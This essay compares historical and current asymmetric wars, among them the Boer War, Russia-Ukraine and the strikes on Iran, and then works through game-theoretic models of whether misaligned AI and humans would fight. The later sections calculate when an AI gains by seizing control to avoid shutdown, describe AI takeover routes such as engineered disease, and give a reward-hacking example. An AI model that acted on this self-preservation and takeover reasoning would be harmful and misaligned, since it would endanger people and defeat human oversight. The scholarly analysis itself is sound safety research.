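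Guerrilla warfare depends on the attacker's restraint, because the fighters leave their families and farms within the enemy's reach. In the South African War of 1899–1902, the British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost. The American defence secretary Robert McNamara concluded in 1967 that forcing North Vietnam to its breaking point would have meant virtual genocide. An attacker that didn't care about killing civilians would have had much better odds of winning than the average for strong states.

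Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, argued that big powers can lose to small countries because the stakes are unequal. The small country may be fighting for its survival. The big power's survival isn't at risk, so the war competes with its other goals for money, soldiers and political support. If victory doesn't come quickly, opposition at home grows until the government gives up. This argument fits the bargaining model, in which a state may have too little to gain from a war to justify the losses, even if it can easily bear them.

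Arreguín-Toft objects that powerful states often treat small wars as vital. Britain, for example, fought two tiny Boer republics because it thought the fate of its empire depended on the sea route to India. He adds that unequal stakes can't explain why some wars between strong and weak sides end quickly, or why weaker sides now win more often than they used to.

His own theory does not explain that trend well either. The last column of the table gives the share of wars that weaker sides would have won if only the mix of strategies had changed and their success rate with each combination of strategies had stayed at its overall average. The mix comes from his 2001 article, which used a slightly shorter list of wars than the book.

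| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Opposite approaches | Weaker side's wins if only the mix had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% | 5.9% | 26% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% | 10.1% | 28% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% | 16.1% | 30% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% | 22.2% | 33% |

The change in strategies accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 39-point rise, so something else must also have helped weaker sides. Arreguín-Toft discusses nationalism, the spread of modern weapons and Cold War rivals who supported opposite sides, and any of these could have contributed.

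The results also depend on how he classifies wars. He counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. That is reasonable for judging whether the attacker achieved its aims, but it exaggerates how often the weaker side won. He also treats a bombing campaign as an attack on civilians if the attacker continued it after evidence that it wasn't working. He therefore classifies some campaigns as attacks on civilians partly because they failed, and then predicts that such attacks will fail.

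A war's recorded outcome also depends on when researchers judge it. A summary of *How the Weak Win Wars* credits the United States with winning its war in Afghanistan in a few months in 2002. The Taliban retook the country in 2021, so the same war can count as a quick victory or as a defeat after twenty years.

### Russia's war on Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 fits Arreguín-Toft's definition of an unequal war. Russia had about three and a half times Ukraine's population and more than four times as many active soldiers. By his measure, which halves the stronger side's power, Russia was about eight times as powerful. Both sides have fought mainly with regular armies, so his theory predicts a quick Russian victory, but they were still fighting in early December 2026. His measure leaves out the weapons, money and intelligence that Ukraine has received from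 abroad.

Ukraine has suffered most of the physical destruction. The World Bank, the United Nations, the European Union and the Ukrainian government estimate the direct damage up to the end of 2025 at $195.1 billion, and economic and social losses at another $666.7 billion, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Rapid Damage and Needs Assessment*. UN News' *Ukraine* (2026) reports that reconstruction and recovery would cost almost $588 billion over ten years, nearly three times Ukraine's output in 2025. This cost overlaps with the direct damage estimate, since much of the money would replace what the war destroyed.

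Some projections made earlier in the war were far off these figures. The Kiel Institute's *Economic Fallout* (2024) used the average of past wars to predict that Ukraine's stock of buildings, machines and infrastructure would be more than $950 billion smaller by 2026. That figure probably includes investment that never took place as well as destruction, but the gap is still a reason to be careful about applying averages to a single war.

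Russia has lost far more soldiers than Ukraine. In November 2026, hackers gave journalists death records from Rosstat, the Russian statistics agency. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) reports at least 490,000 registered military deaths by the end of September, after reporters removed duplicates and checked the records against inheritance files, court rulings and their own list of named dead. Many families wait months or years for a death to be registered, so the reporters used the usual delay to estimate the unregistered deaths, which brought the total to about 700,000.

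The Economist's model estimated that 374,000 to 770,000 Russians would be killed by October 2026, and 1.4 to 2.1 million killed or wounded, according to UA.NEWS's *Russia's casualties in the war against Ukraine could reach 2.1 million soldiers* (2026). In July, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, put Ukraine's military deaths at 125,000 to 150,000, according to Outlook India's *The Human Cost Of Putin's Invasion* (2026). If the central figures are right, Russia has lost soldiers equal to about 0.5 per cent of its population, and Ukraine 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. On that basis, the stronger side has lost more soldiers even in proportion to its population, although many Ukrainian civilians have also died and millions have fled the country.

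The war has also cost Russia money. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russia's military spending rose from about 4 per cent of output in 2021 to about 7 per cent in 2024. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves in 2022, and the European Union made its part of the freeze indefinite in December 2025. EU imports of Russian goods fell from about €160 billion in 2021 to about €36 billion in 2024. Russia replaced part of this trade by selling more oil to China and India, often at a discount. It might also recover the reserves in a settlement, so the freeze gives it something to gain from peace.

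Russia holds about a fifth of Ukraine. It already controlled about 7 per cent before 2022, so the invasion has gained it roughly 75,000 square kilometres, and about nine Russian soldiers have died for each square kilometre gained. These gains had stopped growing by the autumn of 2026. In October Russia lost about 27 square kilometres more than it took, its second monthly net loss in a row, according to the research institute cited in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia breaks yearly troop losses record in Ukraine at 432,519 casualties* (2026).

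By a rough calculation, the war costs Russia far more each year than the newly occupied land could yield. Suppose that land had produced an eighth of Ukraine's pre-war output of about $200 billion, and Russia could take 40 per cent of that, as Germany did from France. Russia would gain $10 billion a year, while its extra military spending, at 3 per cent of Russian output, costs about $65 billion. The 40 per cent figure is generous, because damage is heaviest in front-line regions and major cities, according to DevelopmentAid's *Ukraine faces $588 billion recovery bill over next decade*. Unless Russia's leaders value the land very highly for other reasons, the loss claim is true here and the peace claim is false.

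Overconfidence fits the start of Russia's war in Ukraine better than its later years. Russian columns drove towards Kyiv in February 2022 as if they expected little resistance, and withdrew from the area within six weeks. But more than four years of fighting should have corrected that mistaken belief.

Two other explanations fit the war's length better. One is the commitment problem. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders but broke that promise in 2014 by seizing Crimea. Ukraine has good reason to fear that Russia would use a ceasefire to rearm and then demand more, which is the fear behind Goliath's curse. Russia's government claimed that a Ukraine allied with the West would become a threat. Critics answer that Ukraine had no near prospect of joining NATO in 2022. This weakens the preventive motive but doesn't show that Vladimir Putin disbelieved the claim.

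The other explanation is that the war does Putin himself little harm. The leaked records show that deaths were concentrated in poorer regions and among ethnic minorities, and Rosstat stopped publishing mortality data in 2025. Ending the war may even be dangerous for him. Maria Pevchikh, an investigator at the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny's foundation, argues that a president responsible for 700,000 deaths can't return to ordinary politics (Head Topics, *Leaked Rosstat data suggests over 720,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine war*). She opposes Putin, and nobody outside his circle knows how he weighs the risk. If she is right, each death makes a settlement harder for him to accept, even as it adds to Russia's losses.

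### The attacks on Iran

Unlike Russia, which wanted territory, Israel and the United States attacked Iran mainly to prevent a future threat. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, and the United States struck three nuclear sites there. Both governments said they wanted to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, but Iran denied that it was trying to build one.

By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the United States is only about four times as powerful as Iran, and Israel is much weaker than Iran. The measure doesn't count aircraft, missiles or intelligence, in which both attackers had an overwhelming advantage. They could destroy targets almost anywhere in Iran, but neither tried to occupy it.

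The attackers therefore left a hostile government in place, and in February 2026 they attacked again. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June, but the two sides soon disagreed about the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage that had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. In late November President Trump threatened to resume strikes from January 2027 if there was no agreement, according to El Destape's *Trump amenaza con un nuevo bombardeo contra Irán y recrudece el conflicto*. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that talks were still deadlocked on 1 December.

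In Powell's model of preventive war, fighting settles the matter permanently, but air strikes on Iran may only delay a bomb. Suppose a year without an Iranian bomb is worth 1 to the attacker, each later year is worth nine tenths of the one before, and a round of strikes costs 3. The strikes would be worth 10 if they ended the danger permanently, but only 1.9, less than they cost, if they delayed it by two years. The delay would have to last about three and a half years to justify the strikes.

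New threats can also replace the old one. In late November Israel's defence minister said, without giving details, that Iran was developing chemical weapons. Iran dismissed the claim as propaganda. Whether or not the claim is true, a state that attacks a hostile government to stay safe still has to worry about other weapons that government might build.

Iran is much weaker in the air, but it could make the war expensive by threatening ships. At least 19 vessels were attacked in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, according to a shipping analysis cited in CBS News' *Live Updates*. Traffic through the strait was about 65 per cent below its pre-war level in the week to 18 November, the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Пробив* reports. On 4 December, oil still cost over 30 per cent more than before the February attack. American officials say the shipping lanes are safe and Gulf oil exports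 have recovered.

Iran has lost a great deal too. The American navy has blockaded its ports and turned back 163 vessels. In November the American military claimed that the blockade had stopped more than $30 billion of crude oil exports. Some of these exports may only be delayed, since Iran can sell the oil later if the blockade ends.

Much of the cost falls on countries that had no part in the decision to attack. Importers everywhere pay more for oil, and the Kiel Institute estimated in 2024 that a war in Iran could cost the world economy up to $1.7 trillion over five years. It thought this figure was probably high, because sanctions had already cut much of Iran's trade. America's Gulf partners also lost faith in its security guarantee, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026). Estimates of lost output don't include this harm to the United States.

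Each government talks as if it can outlast the other. Trump says the blockade is enough and that he doesn't need a deal. Iran's top security official says Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait are not negotiable. These statements could be bluffs, since each side gains by convincing the other that it can hold out longer.

The negotiations also show a commitment problem on a small scale. Iran wants the United States to meet its demands first, and promises to open the strait afterwards. In September it proposed a seven-day schedule. Mediators suggested two days, and Iran's foreign minister later said even two hours would be enough. A shorter schedule helps because the side that goes first risks less before it learns whether the other will keep its word. It helps less with demands such as access to Iran's frozen money, which the United States could not easily recover once Iran had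 spent it. By late November Washington had not agreed.

### Countries that gave in

Ukraine and Iran both resisted. Disputes in which the weaker side gave in are much harder to find in Arreguín-Toft's data, which include only wars with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. This excludes countries that surrender without fighting or lose within hours. In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela's capital and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump has since boasted of winning that war in one day, but the raid killed far fewer than 1,000 people, so it would not appear in such a count.

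These omissions can make weak states look much more successful than they are. Imagine 100 disputes between very unequal states. In 55 of them the weaker side gives in, in 25 the stronger side wins within days, and the other 20 become long wars, with each side winning 10. If only the long wars are recorded, the weaker side has won half of them, even though the stronger side got its way in 90 of the 100 disputes.

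The attacker's success rate in recent wars is therefore a poor guide to the odds an attacker faces. That rate, 0.49 since 1950, comes from wars in which the weaker side chose to resist, and it probably did so more often where it had good prospects. In the earlier example of a war that destroys 30 per cent of the prize and costs the attacker 0.05, the weaker side could keep at most 0.42 if the attacker's chance of winning were 0.9, and at most 0.71 if it were 0.49.

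The records also leave out disputes in which the strong state dropped its demands because its losses in a war would have been too great. Leaving out these successes for the weaker side biases the count in the other direction. Historians would have to collect demands instead of wars to find out which omission is more common, but a demand that succeeds quietly may leave little evidence.

Statistics on wars and their dead leave out the harm done to countries that yield to a stronger state without fighting. In the autumn of 1939, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet military bases, while Finland refused to cede territory and fought. Finland lost about 25,000 soldiers and a tenth of its land but remained independent. The Soviet Union annexed the other three countries in 1940 and deported tens of thousands of their people the following year.

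## Humans and AI of comparable strength: the case for peace through trade

In all the wars described so far, both sides were human. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein ask whether people and AI systems would also fight. They argue that trade could keep the peace if the law let AI systems own property and make contracts. Their argument is about AI that could hurt people badly in a war but might also lose.

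### Which AI systems the argument covers

Salib and Goldstein consider AGI that is at least partly misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers or other people want it to have. It can also reason strategically, predicting what people will do and planning accordingly. The argument concerns only the AGI's behaviour, so it applies whether or not the AGI is conscious.

Misalignment can arise when developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, an AI learned a boat-racing game by getting rewards for hitting balloons along the course. It circled in a lagoon and hit the same few balloons repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

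The article covers only AI systems of "moderate power". People can reliably control a low-power system, such as GPT-4, whatever its goals. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity, and it might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. A moderate-power system has roughly human abilities, though it may be well above or below the human level. It has some chance of escaping human control, but an all-out conflict would be dangerous for it too. Salib and Goldstein choose this range because they think law can make a difference there. They expect most systems to fall within it in the short and medium term.

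### Why both sides attack

Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it, and the company may change or delete it at will. If the system shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company gains by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. But a deleted system can't pursue its goals, so it has a reason to resist. The police, and perhaps eventually the army, would side with the company. An AI that harmed only the company's chief executive would soon face everyone else, so if it attacks at all, its best option is to disempower people permanently. People have the same reason to make sure an AI they attack can't recover.

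The company gets most of the benefit of a shutdown, but everyone bears the risk of retaliation. The company is like Jackson and Morelli's biased leader, who keeps the gains from war and leaves most of the costs to others.

In Salib and Goldstein's first game, each side can attack the other or ignore it. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
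| AI ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with much more at stake than two caps. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and get 1000 each.

The waste claim holds here because any attack reduces the total below 6000. The loss claim holds if both sides attack, but not for a side that attacks an unprepared opponent, since that side gets 5000 instead of 3000.

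Dividing the 6000 differently would not help, because each side could get 5000 by catching the other unprepared, and no division gives both that much. Powell's first-strike problem has the same structure. For both sides to prefer peace to a surprise attack, they would need more than 10,000 between them, so the total has to grow.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, including some under which each side would rather leave the other alone if it expected the same in return. They use the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

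### Why penalties and basic protection are not enough

The threat of punishment, the usual legal response to dangerous behaviour, barely deters an AI that already expects people to delete it, because it has little more to lose.

People could instead give AI systems some basic protection, such as a right not to be deleted, and still make them work mainly for human purposes. In Salib and Goldstein's example, when the AI obeys and people exploit it, this protection raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1500 and lowers the human payoff from 5000 to 3500. The AI then gets more by obeying than by fighting (1000), and people get more by exploiting it than by leaving it alone (3000).

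This peace could break down if people became kinder. If they left the AI alone, it could gain by attacking them, because it would get 5000 instead of 3000.

Whether this works also depends on the exact payoffs. The protection has to give the AI more than 1000 and leave people with more than 3000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3999 instead of 5000, no transfer could meet both conditions. Even when a suitable transfer exists, all of it comes out of people's payoff, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep honouring it.

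### Small contracts instead of one large promise

People and AI could sign a contract not to fight, but Salib and Goldstein conclude that neither side can credibly promise to spare the institutions that would enforce it. If the AI broke the contract and won, no court would be left to hear the case, and perhaps nobody would be left to bring it. If people broke the contract and destroyed the AI, the party with a right to sue would no longer exist.

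A court can enforce a small contract because the court still exists after one side breaks it. Suppose an AI agrees to design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If the buyer takes the design but withholds the computing time, a judge can order the buyer to provide it.

In the article's example of such a sale, each side gets 1 if they don't trade and 3 if both keep the bargain. Without a court, a party that takes the other's goods or money and gives nothing in return gets 5, so neither dares to go first. If a court makes cheats pay damages and legal costs, cheating yields only 2, and both do better by keeping the bargain.

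Contracts are of little use to an AI whose owner can confiscate what it earns, so it also needs the right to hold property. It needs to be able to sue people who damage it too, since an offer from someone free to damage it would be closer to a threat. As a warning about insecure property, Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it arrested, including money they owed to others. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese as a result.

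Corporations already have these rights, although they are not human and pursue their own goals. Salib and Goldstein would withhold some other rights for safety. They would deny AIs a right to privacy because an AI could use it to hide new abilities, which would make it harder to judge the odds of a conflict. They would also deny AIs the rights to improve and copy themselves, because either could change the balance of power quickly.

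### How much trade peace requires

Once AI systems have these rights, each side chooses in every round between trading and attacking. A round of trade brings each side 3, and they can trade again. An attack ends the game with the payoffs in the first table, where a surprise attack brings the attacker 5000. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned more than that, with 5001.

This calculation values a gain in the distant future the same as a gain today. If future gains are discounted, adding more rounds is enough only when the discount factor is high enough, though Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general only mean that more rounds were needed. If a gain in the next round is worth δ times the same gain now, trading for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5000 only when δ is above 0.9994.

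| Discount factor per round | Value of trading for ever | Rounds until trade is worth more than 5000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.9995 | 6000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5000 | Never |
| 0.999 | 3000 | Never |

The longer each round lasts, the more patience this requires. If the two sides trade once a day, a factor of 0.9994 means that a gain a year from now is worth about 80 per cent of the same gain today, and many people are more patient than that. If they trade once a year, next year's gain has to be worth at least 99.94 per cent of this year's, and few people or firms are that patient. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements, which is closer to daily trade.

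The risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. Even a perfectly patient AI would prefer to attack if the chance of losing its trade for good was more than about 1 in 1,667 each round. For peace to last, the two sides must also not know which round will be the last, as Salib and Goldstein note. The reason is the same as in Chupilkin's games.

In their game, an attack replaces everything the attacker earned before. A real attacker could probably keep its earlier profits and might seize some of its partner's. Suppose δ is 0.9995, so future trade is always worth 6000, and the attacker captures the original 5000 plus half of what its partner has saved from trade. If the partner saves everything, attacking becomes the better choice after 667 rounds. Trade could still prevent an attack if its value grew as both sides became richer. But a long record of profitable trade wouldn't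 be enough by itself, because it also makes the partner a richer target.

### Why trust still matters

Even when trade is worth more than 5000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If the AI expects people to attack, it gets 1000 by fighting and 0 by offering to trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and add that cooperation is the rational choice when it pays far more than conflict.

The last column gives the highest chance a side can assign to an immediate attack by the other and still be better off trading, ignoring discounting.

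| Rounds of trade expected | Value of trade to each side | Highest tolerable chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5001 | 0.1% |
| 1,700 | 5100 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 6000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 91% |

Peace becomes possible at 1,667 rounds, but the slightest suspicion would still be enough to start a war. A secure peace needs considerably more trade. At 5,000 rounds, either side would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking first.

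Salib and Goldstein think the law can help create this trust. By granting AIs rights and then honouring many small contracts, people would show that they understood the gains from trade and meant to keep trading. Passing such laws would be slow, which they see as a reason to start early. The same slowness would make the rights harder to take away, and so more credible.

The case for peace through trade draws on evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Saumitra Jha found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the idea that shared economic interests can change people's attitudes. But the people in both studies lived under governments with police and courts,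 and none of them was deciding whether to launch a surprise attack that would end the conflict for good.

Peace through trade also lasts only as long as people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that does every job better than people and whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it gains by paying people to maintain its machines, because human workers don't run on chips. If it is short of energy, it does better to do the work itself and seize the power supply, because people need energy to live and would use more of it for the same work. In their model, then, peace can depend on which resource is scarce.

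### Fear of being switched off

Patience makes both sides more peaceful in Salib and Goldstein's game. It has the opposite effect in the model in Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026). An AI earns a reward of 1 in every period it operates, but in each period people shut it down permanently with probability s. The AI can end this risk by seizing control, but it then loses C and the current period's reward.

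If the AI stays under human control, its expected reward is 1/(1 − δ(1 − s)). If it seizes control, it gets δ/(1 − δ) − C, where C is the reward it loses by attacking. With a discount factor δ of 0.99 and a shutdown risk s of 1 per cent per period, these come to 50.25 and 99 − C. The AI therefore gains by attacking if C is below 48.75, almost 49 periods' worth of reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, it wouldn't attack even if C were zero and the risk of shutdown were 50 per cent.

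Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds, which is unrealistic for an AI of comparable strength. The last column of the next table instead gives the chance of success the AI would need if attacking itself caused the AI no losses but failure led to immediate shutdown. The discount factor is 0.99 throughout.

| Risk of shutdown per period | Highest cost worth paying if success is certain | Chance of success needed if attacking is free |
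|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.75 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 8.0 | 92% |
| 0.01% | Attack never pays | Attack never pays |

An AI that could lose a war is therefore much less dangerous if it faces little risk of shutdown. This supports the part of Salib and Goldstein's proposal that would let AI systems sue people who damage them. If the shutdown risk were 1 per cent, trade alone would have to raise the AI's income by 97 per cent to make a free and certain takeover unprofitable.

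The two models disagree about patience because they make different assumptions about what an attacker gains. Salib and Goldstein's attacker receives 5000 at once and gives up a long stream of trade, so a patient attacker has more to lose. Saklakov's attacker accepts a loss now to protect a long stream of rewards, so patience makes attacking more attractive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also found that patience favors war in their model of rivals who could end an arms race by winning one. Making AI systems more patient would therefore not be a safeguard by itself, because the effect depends on whether their future looks safer with people in control or without them.

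Saklakov also argues that if an AI would lose nothing by attacking, people who know this will try to shut it down first, which leaves the AI no reason to wait. Peace can therefore be an equilibrium only if the AI would lose by attacking. Governments that fear an attack could also provoke one. If they raised the risk of shutdown in the table from 0.1 to 1 per cent, an AI with a 60 per cent chance of success would switch from preferring peace to preferring an attack.

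### Why people and AI might misjudge each other

In both models, each side knows the payoffs. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein drops that assumption and applies Fearon's bargaining model to people and AGI. He concludes that the usual causes of war would be especially strong between them.

One cause of war is disagreement about who would win. People and AI could disagree about this because an AI's strength in a war is hard to predict. Researchers test AI systems, but nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice exam into a chance of victory, and there has been no war between people and AI to learn from. Developers don't write an AI's strategies, and the training process that produces them is hard to interpret. A system may also behave differently in a new situation than it did in testing.

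Goldstein recognises that two sides can agree on their chances in a war even when its outcome is hard to predict. He still expects humans and AIs to disagree, because an AI may analyse the same evidence differently and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. Someone who thinks humans are certain to win has little reason to bargain.

If people think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning and the AI puts its own chance at 40 per cent, the two sides disagree by 30 percentage points. A peaceful division exists only if their combined costs of war would exceed 30 per cent of the value of the prize. A very destructive war would leave room for a mistake of that size, but a quick cyberattack might not.

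### When AI grows stronger

Goldstein's second cause is the growth of AI's power. AI systems have improved steadily as developers have used more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI systems that help build better ones could speed up progress. People might then prefer to fight while they still have good odds. An AI that expected this would have a reason to strike first.

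Salib and Goldstein claim that mutually beneficial rights avoid this trap. The earlier example of a declining side, in which peace required the weighted costs of war to be at least 3.4 times the prize's yearly yield, allows a rough test. Suppose war permanently ends all trade between the two sides but destroys nothing. With the same discount factor as before, trade keeps the peace if each side gains at least 18 per cent of the prize's yearly yield from it every year, which is a lot but not absurd. But if people expect the AI to stop needing them within a few years, future trade is worth much less to them and the motive for preventive war returns.

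Some bargains would themselves shift power. Goldstein gives the example of an off switch. People may want every powerful AI to have one, but an AI that agrees to it becomes weaker in every later dispute. By Powell's calculation, if a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, such a shift can cause it only by changing each side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. A reliable off switch would probably change it by more than that, whereas a limit on how many computers an AI may use could be tightened in small steps.

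### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein also worries about how a war would be fought. Enemies often limit a war without a formal agreement by stopping at a focal point, an obvious line that each side expects the other to respect. The economist Thomas Schelling gave shorelines and the ban on using nuclear weapons as examples. Such limits work best when both sides have something similar to protect, as when each spares the other's cities to save its own.

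An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, so people could not attack them without endangering themselves. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Without familiar limits, either side could easily doubt that the other will.

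The lack of limits makes a war worse once it starts, but it could also make one less likely. If both sides expect any fight to become total, both expect to lose more by fighting, which widens the bargaining range. Goldstein's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about escalation than as an explanation of why a war would begin.

### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein suggests measures against each cause:

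- Researchers could test military abilities more carefully, run wargames, learn to interpret AI systems and design them to analyse evidence as people do.
- Governments could limit how fast AI improves and restrict the use of AI to build better AI.
- People could give AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, with a border that both sides can recognise.
- Each side could publish a list that matches human cities with computing centres of equal importance, an idea that Goldstein takes from the physicist Leo Szilard.
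- AI systems could receive property and contract rights, and take part in democratic government.

Some of these measures could undermine others. A territory would give an AI something to lose, but it could also help many AI systems organise as a state. Elsewhere, Goldstein suggests making such cooperation harder by building AI systems that think in very different ways. He also expects AI systems to resist some bargains, including a limit on AI's growth.

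### Promises that only a machine could make

Most of these difficulties would shrink if either side could bind itself. Some writers, including Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), think that AI systems may be able to make commitments that people cannot.

One way to do so would be to show the other side their code. Suppose Bill and Rose each send a computer program to decide whether to give up a cap, and each program can read the other. Bill's program gives up his cap only if Rose's program is identical to it, and Rose sends the same program. Both then give up their caps, and each gets 2. If Bill instead sends a program that keeps his cap, Rose's program keeps hers too, and he gets only 1. Neither gains by cheating, even though they play only once and no court is involved.

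People have no code to show, so this solution would work only for an AI's promises to people. That might still be enough, because if the rising side in Powell's model is an AI that can prove it will keep its promise, people lose their reason for preventive war.

It would be difficult to prove that an AI will keep a promise. Having a copy of its code is very different from knowing how it will behave, and Saklakov points out that working out a complex agent's best strategy can take more computation than is practical. A promise by one version of a system might also not bind the next.

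The same ability could make threats more dangerous. In the earlier example of a side that wins nine times in ten, the two sides could avoid war by agreeing to give it any share of the prize between 0.85 and 0.95. If that side were an AI and bound itself to fight unless it got at least 0.95, people would have to accept their worst deal in the range to avoid war. If people had already bound themselves to concede no more than 0.85, the two would fight even though both would prefer any deal in between.

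### Rights that make AI stronger

Salib and Goldstein call it a serious concern that an AI could use the rights they propose to become rich and then use its wealth to defeat people. They reply that an AI able to win a war would still keep the peace as long as it expected to gain more from trade than from war. They would also make its rights conditional on its not using its wealth to become more dangerous. They add that punishment can deter an AI only once it has property to lose.

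This is a good reply while people can still take the property away, but it becomes weaker as the AI grows stronger. Suppose trade is worth 10,000 to each side. In the original game, the AI prefers trading as long as it puts the chance of a human attack below 83 per cent. If it grew strong enough to get 4,000 instead of 1,000 from a war in which both attack, that limit would fall to 56 per cent. The AI would still prefer trade if it trusted people, but less suspicion would be enough to make it fight. But refusing the rights wouldn't stop companies from making AI more powerful, so granting them is more dangerous than refusing only if they speed up that growth enough to outweigh the gains from trade.

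### When there are many AI systems

Both of Goldstein's works treat AI as one party, although there may be millions of systems owned by rival companies. Salib and Goldstein reply that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate would act as a single decision-maker. They also think the first AGI might draw investment away from others. Neither point applies if several companies build different systems at about the same time.

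Goldstein argues that AI systems wouldn't need a government to fight. They could start with strikes against the companies that use them, pool their money, and later organise their own protection and taxes. They could also fight a guerrilla war or a civil war with only loose coordination.

Divisions among AI systems could protect people in some cases. Goldstein borrows Schelling's image of a man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty because nobody in the mob wants to go first. But having more separate systems also creates more chances for one of them to attack. If 100 powerful systems each had an independent 1 per cent chance of starting a war in a given year, the chance of at least one starting a war would be 63 per cent. Saklakov similarly conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from a takeover could draw all the others into a conflict.

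Property rights might reduce the danger of an AI attacking people. An AI that earned its income by trading with people would lose customers if another AI attacked them, so it would have a reason to warn people or help stop the attack. It would have much less reason if it expected the attacker to win and share the proceeds.

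## Humans and much more capable AI: whether war would still be costly

Salib and Goldstein's argument does not cover AI systems that could reliably overpower humanity. Such a system might lose almost nothing by going to war. But an AI could be far better than people at most tasks and still depend on people for some, so each loss it might suffer from war has to be checked separately.

### Which costs would remain

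An AI that wanted only land and energy would lose little from human resistance, since it could kill or remove the people who fought back, as settlers did in North America. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out in a reply to Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that AI systems also don't get sick. An engineered disease could kill people without damaging anything else the AI wanted. Barnett answered that in the near term a pandemic would cause a recession, and any survivors would retaliate while people still controlled most of the physical world.

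An AI could remain vulnerable to damage to its power and chip supplies for longer. Suppose its chips last five years, so that a fifth of them fail each year. It would lose 40 per cent of its computing power if it needed two years after a war to restart production with robots, and all of it if it needed five. This vulnerability disappears once robots can run the mines, chip factories and power stations without people.

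The loss of human work is now the largest cost of war. According to *AGI and war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most of the value of production goes to people, and less goes to natural resources and physical capital. An attacker who killed the people would therefore destroy most of what it could gain by winning. That would no longer be true if AI could do the same work.

Lost knowledge would probably matter for a shorter time. An AI can copy books, designs and software without keeping their authors alive. Some skills have never been written down, such as an engineer's sense of why a chip factory is producing too many faulty chips, but an AI could learn many of them before a war by working beside the people who have them.

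As the AI grows stronger, it becomes less likely to lose a war, but it also has more to lose. By Powell's condition, a side that already holds 99 per cent of the world's resources gains by fighting for the rest only if its chance of losing everything and its costs of fighting total less than 1 per cent.

The earlier formula for conquest, p(1 − d)u − c_A, combines these costs. Here p is the AI's chance of winning, d is the share of the prize that war destroys, u is the share of the remainder that the AI can use without people's help, and c_A is the AI's cost of fighting. In the table, the prize is everything people own, and the figures are only illustrations.

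| The AI's position | p | d | u | c_A | War is worth | Most that people could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs many people | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Needs few people | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Needs nobody | 0.999 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Needs nobody, but people can wreck its power and chip plants | 0.999 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

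One large cost could therefore protect people even if all the other costs of war had disappeared. But people would have to stop the AI from disabling their means of sabotage before they could use it. They would also have to be willing to destroy power stations that supply their own homes and hospitals.

### Barnett's case for peace

Barnett thinks most misaligned AI systems would have no strong reason to harm people if the law let them own property and trade. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it steals, people may switch it off, and then it can't make any more paperclips, so it does better to earn money and buy them.

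This threat is weaker against a much stronger AI, so he adds another argument. As people become less important to the economy, AI systems will find it easier to harm them but will also have less reason to do so. Hunter-gatherers today control so little that they almost never stand in the way of anyone's plans. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a motive to fight them.

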